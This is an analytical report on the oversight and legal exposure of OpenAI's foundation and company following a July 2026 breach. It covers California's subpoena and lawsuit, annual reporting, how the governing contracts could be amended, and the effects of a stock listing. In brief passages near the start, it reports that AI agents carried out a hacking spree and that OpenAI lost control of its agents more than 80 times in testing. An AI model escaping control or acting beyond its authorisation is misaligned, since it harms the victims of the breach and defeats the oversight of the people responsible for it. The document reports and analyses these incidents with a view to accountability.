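California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into the July 2026 breach and, weeks later, at the end of September, served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI over the breach on 16 November, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

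The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the foundation and the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Its caption cites California's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, so Attorney General Rob Bonta can win without proving a breach of the memorandum.

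Two of the allegations concern information:

- OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.
- It answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

No court has ruled on these claims yet. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint, so the case had barely begun in early December.

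If the figure of 80 is right, the committee should ask for the complete list. It has no publicly known right to receive the list automatically, and no public information shows whether it already has the list. The company may well be more open with its parent than with a regulator who is likely to sue. Still, the episode suggests that a legal right to information can produce very little when whoever holds the information resists.

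The lawsuit also affects whether the foundation will enforce its own rights. The foundation and the company are now defendants in the same case, and a letter from Kolter complaining that managers had hidden an incident could help the other side. Lawyers might therefore advise the foundation to put less in writing. But its directors need to be able to show that they tried to find out what had happened, so asking is probably safer for the committee's members.

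Bonta may also obtain an injunction or a settlement that requires the company to report incidents to the committee by a fixed deadline, a requirement the memorandum lacks. This is speculative, but it would be a natural remedy for a case about poor monitoring.

Another California inquiry may be under way. Two leaders of EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of nonprofits critical of the restructuring, wrote on 22 July that Bonta's office had confirmed an "ongoing investigation into OpenAI" in response to a public records request. OpenAI had disclosed its role in the breach only the day before, so that investigation probably began earlier and concerned something else.

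### Shareholders and the public

Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law requires plaintiffs to together own at least 2% of a public benefit corporation's shares to sue over a failure to balance profit, its public benefit and the interests of people it affects. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation, that is about $17 billion in shares. The foundation and Microsoft clearly own enough, but most employees and small investors don't, unless a great many of them join together.

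A shareholder suit under section 367 is a poor way to get the foundation its log. The shareholders aren't parties to the foundation's contracts, so they would have to argue that withholding the log was a failure to balance interests. Directors satisfy their duty to balance interests if they make an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. The mission-only rule also replaces balancing on safety questions, so it is unclear whether section 367 covers a claim that directors broke that rule.

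Commercial investors also have little reason to bring the case. Giving the committee more information can lead to more delayed releases, and investors bear part of the cost of those delays.

The foundation's beneficiaries generally can't sue. Elon Musk sued as an early donor, but a judge dismissed his case after the jury found he had sued too late, according to the Associated Press' *We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it* (2026). This leaves open whether a donor who sued in time could have won.

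### The annual report

Paragraph 17 of the memorandum requires the company to publish "fully public reports at least annually" that demonstrate its progress toward the mission. Every public benefit corporation must separately send its shareholders a statement every two years, though one document could satisfy both requirements.

No report under paragraph 17 is known to have appeared by early December 2026. The memorandum doesn't set a date for the first report, but the natural reading is that it was due by 28 October 2026, a year after the recapitalization. If so, it is probably late. OpenAI could argue that "annually" means once in each calendar year or after the end of a financial year, which would give it somewhat longer.

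A late report would be an easy breach to prove, because anyone can check whether the report exists. California could take the foundation to the San Francisco court over it, although raising the issue by phone or at a quarterly meeting would be a more proportionate first step.

The report might not reveal much about oversight even when it appears. The company must demonstrate progress toward its mission, and it could try to do that with figures on ChatGPT's users and the foundation's grants. Paragraph 17 doesn't mention the committee. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to cover eight topics, most of them about oversight. It wants specific numbers for the staff and funding that support the committee, so outsiders can compare them from year to year.

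That comparison would be the most useful part. If the first report listed two full-time evaluators working for the committee, the company would find it hard to provide none the following year without anyone noticing.

### Which rights are easiest to change

The foundation's information rights are spread over several documents, some much easier to amend than others. The table is based on the public text of the memorandum, and the unpublished documents may contain further protections.

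| Document | Who must agree to a change | What California hears |
|---|---|---|
| Mission article of the company's charter | The company's board, normally its shareholders, and the foundation in writing | 21 days' notice of a change to the mission |
| Company bylaws | The foundation must approve only changes that disproportionately harm it as Class N holder | No promised notice |
| Corporate Governance Guidelines | The company and the foundation in writing | No promised notice |
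| Approval contract | The company and the foundation | A prompt copy of material amendments |
| Services agreement | The company and the foundation | No promised copy |
| 2024 board consent | The foundation's board alone | Advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority |
| California memorandum | To terminate it, the foundation and the attorney general in writing | Its own consent is necessary |

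The two contracts are easier to amend than the charter. The company and the foundation could change either one without a shareholder vote or advance notice to California, and nine people sit on both boards. The company can't terminate the services agreement on its own, but the two sides could agree to weaken it.

The memorandum sets a minimum. If the parties removed the committee's approval right from the contract, the foundation would break paragraph 9, and California would soon have the amended text. Smaller changes are the greater risk. For example, if the contract gave the committee ten days with the full test reports before a release, an amendment could cut that to two days and a summary and still leave "an effective approval right" on paper. OpenAI's lawyers might also decide that such a change wasn't material and that they didn't need to send it to California.

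The services agreement is even less protected. The parties could narrow "advanced research" to published research, and California might learn of the change only by asking. Because of their duties to the charity, the foundation's directors would need a good reason to give up a valuable right for nothing, but an attorney general can't challenge an amendment without seeing it. A promise to send California the services agreement and its amendments would solve most of this problem.

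The foundation's board could also decide, under paragraph 2, to give up the Class N stock. The foundation would then lose its power over directors and its approval rights under paragraph 7. Paragraphs 9 to 11 do not require the foundation to hold that stock, so the committee's rights and the observer seat would formally remain. They would be harder to enforce, because the foundation could no longer threaten to replace directors who ignored them.

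As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain knew of no changes to the charter and no sign that the company had acted without the foundation's approval where it was required. The parties could have amended the contracts without outsiders knowing.

### What a stock-market listing would change

OpenAI has ruled out listing before 2027. When it announced its confidential filing in June, it said going public might take a while because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company".

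Going public wouldn't by itself cancel the foundation's contracts. But companies usually adopt a new charter and bylaws when they list their shares, and investors might ask for limits on a committee that can stop a product launch. The foundation would have to approve any weakening of its Class N rights. California would get 21 days' notice of a material change to the charter, but no such notice period applies to changes to the contracts. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will survive. The Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, published a statement from a member of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asking Bonta to revisit the memorandum. He couldn't rewrite it alone, but OpenAI would have a strong reason to settle with him if it wanted to go public.

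The coalition's case to investors is nearly the opposite of its case to Bonta. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, published in Fortune in July, Aguilar and Bracy (2026) argued that Class N stock is a risk that buyers of OpenAI's shares may not know about, because the foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the company's board, while putting its mission ahead of the share price. They asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to pause the listing or make it conditional on full disclosure of such risks.

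They are right that the foundation could do this, but they overstate its power when they write that the stock gives it "sole authority" over safety and security decisions. The company's own board and managers make most of those decisions, and the committee reviews them. The proposed disclosure would help the committee too, because OpenAI would have to explain publicly how its approval right works.

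A listing would also make it far easier to sue under section 367. Shareholders of a listed company need only 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, so the threshold would fall from about $17 billion to $2 million. Many more investors, including those who thought the company was giving safety too much weight, could then sue the directors for failing to balance interests.

If the company listed its shares, securities law would put new conditions on what it tells the foundation. Under Regulation FD, the federal rule on selective disclosure, a listed company that deliberately gives important unpublished information to shareholders who are likely to trade on it must publish that information at the same time. The foundation would be such a shareholder, since it may want to sell shares to pay for grants. News that the committee was about to halt a major model would very likely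 count as important.

Regulation FD has an exception for anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential, so OpenAI could keep sending Kolter everything he now receives if the foundation signed a suitable agreement. The company could fairly cite the rule as a reason to ask for confidentiality, but not as a reason to withhold a safety report.

Confidentiality wouldn't remove the limits on trading that already come with the observer seat. The foundation could work within those limits by scheduling share sales in advance, at a time when it had no important unpublished information. Such times might be rare with a committee that continually reviews unreleased models. Alternatively, the foundation could keep the committee's information from the people who decide on share sales. This would be simple enough for finance staff, but if the full board approved large sales, the committee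 might have to keep safety findings from the directors whose votes it needs to enforce its rights.
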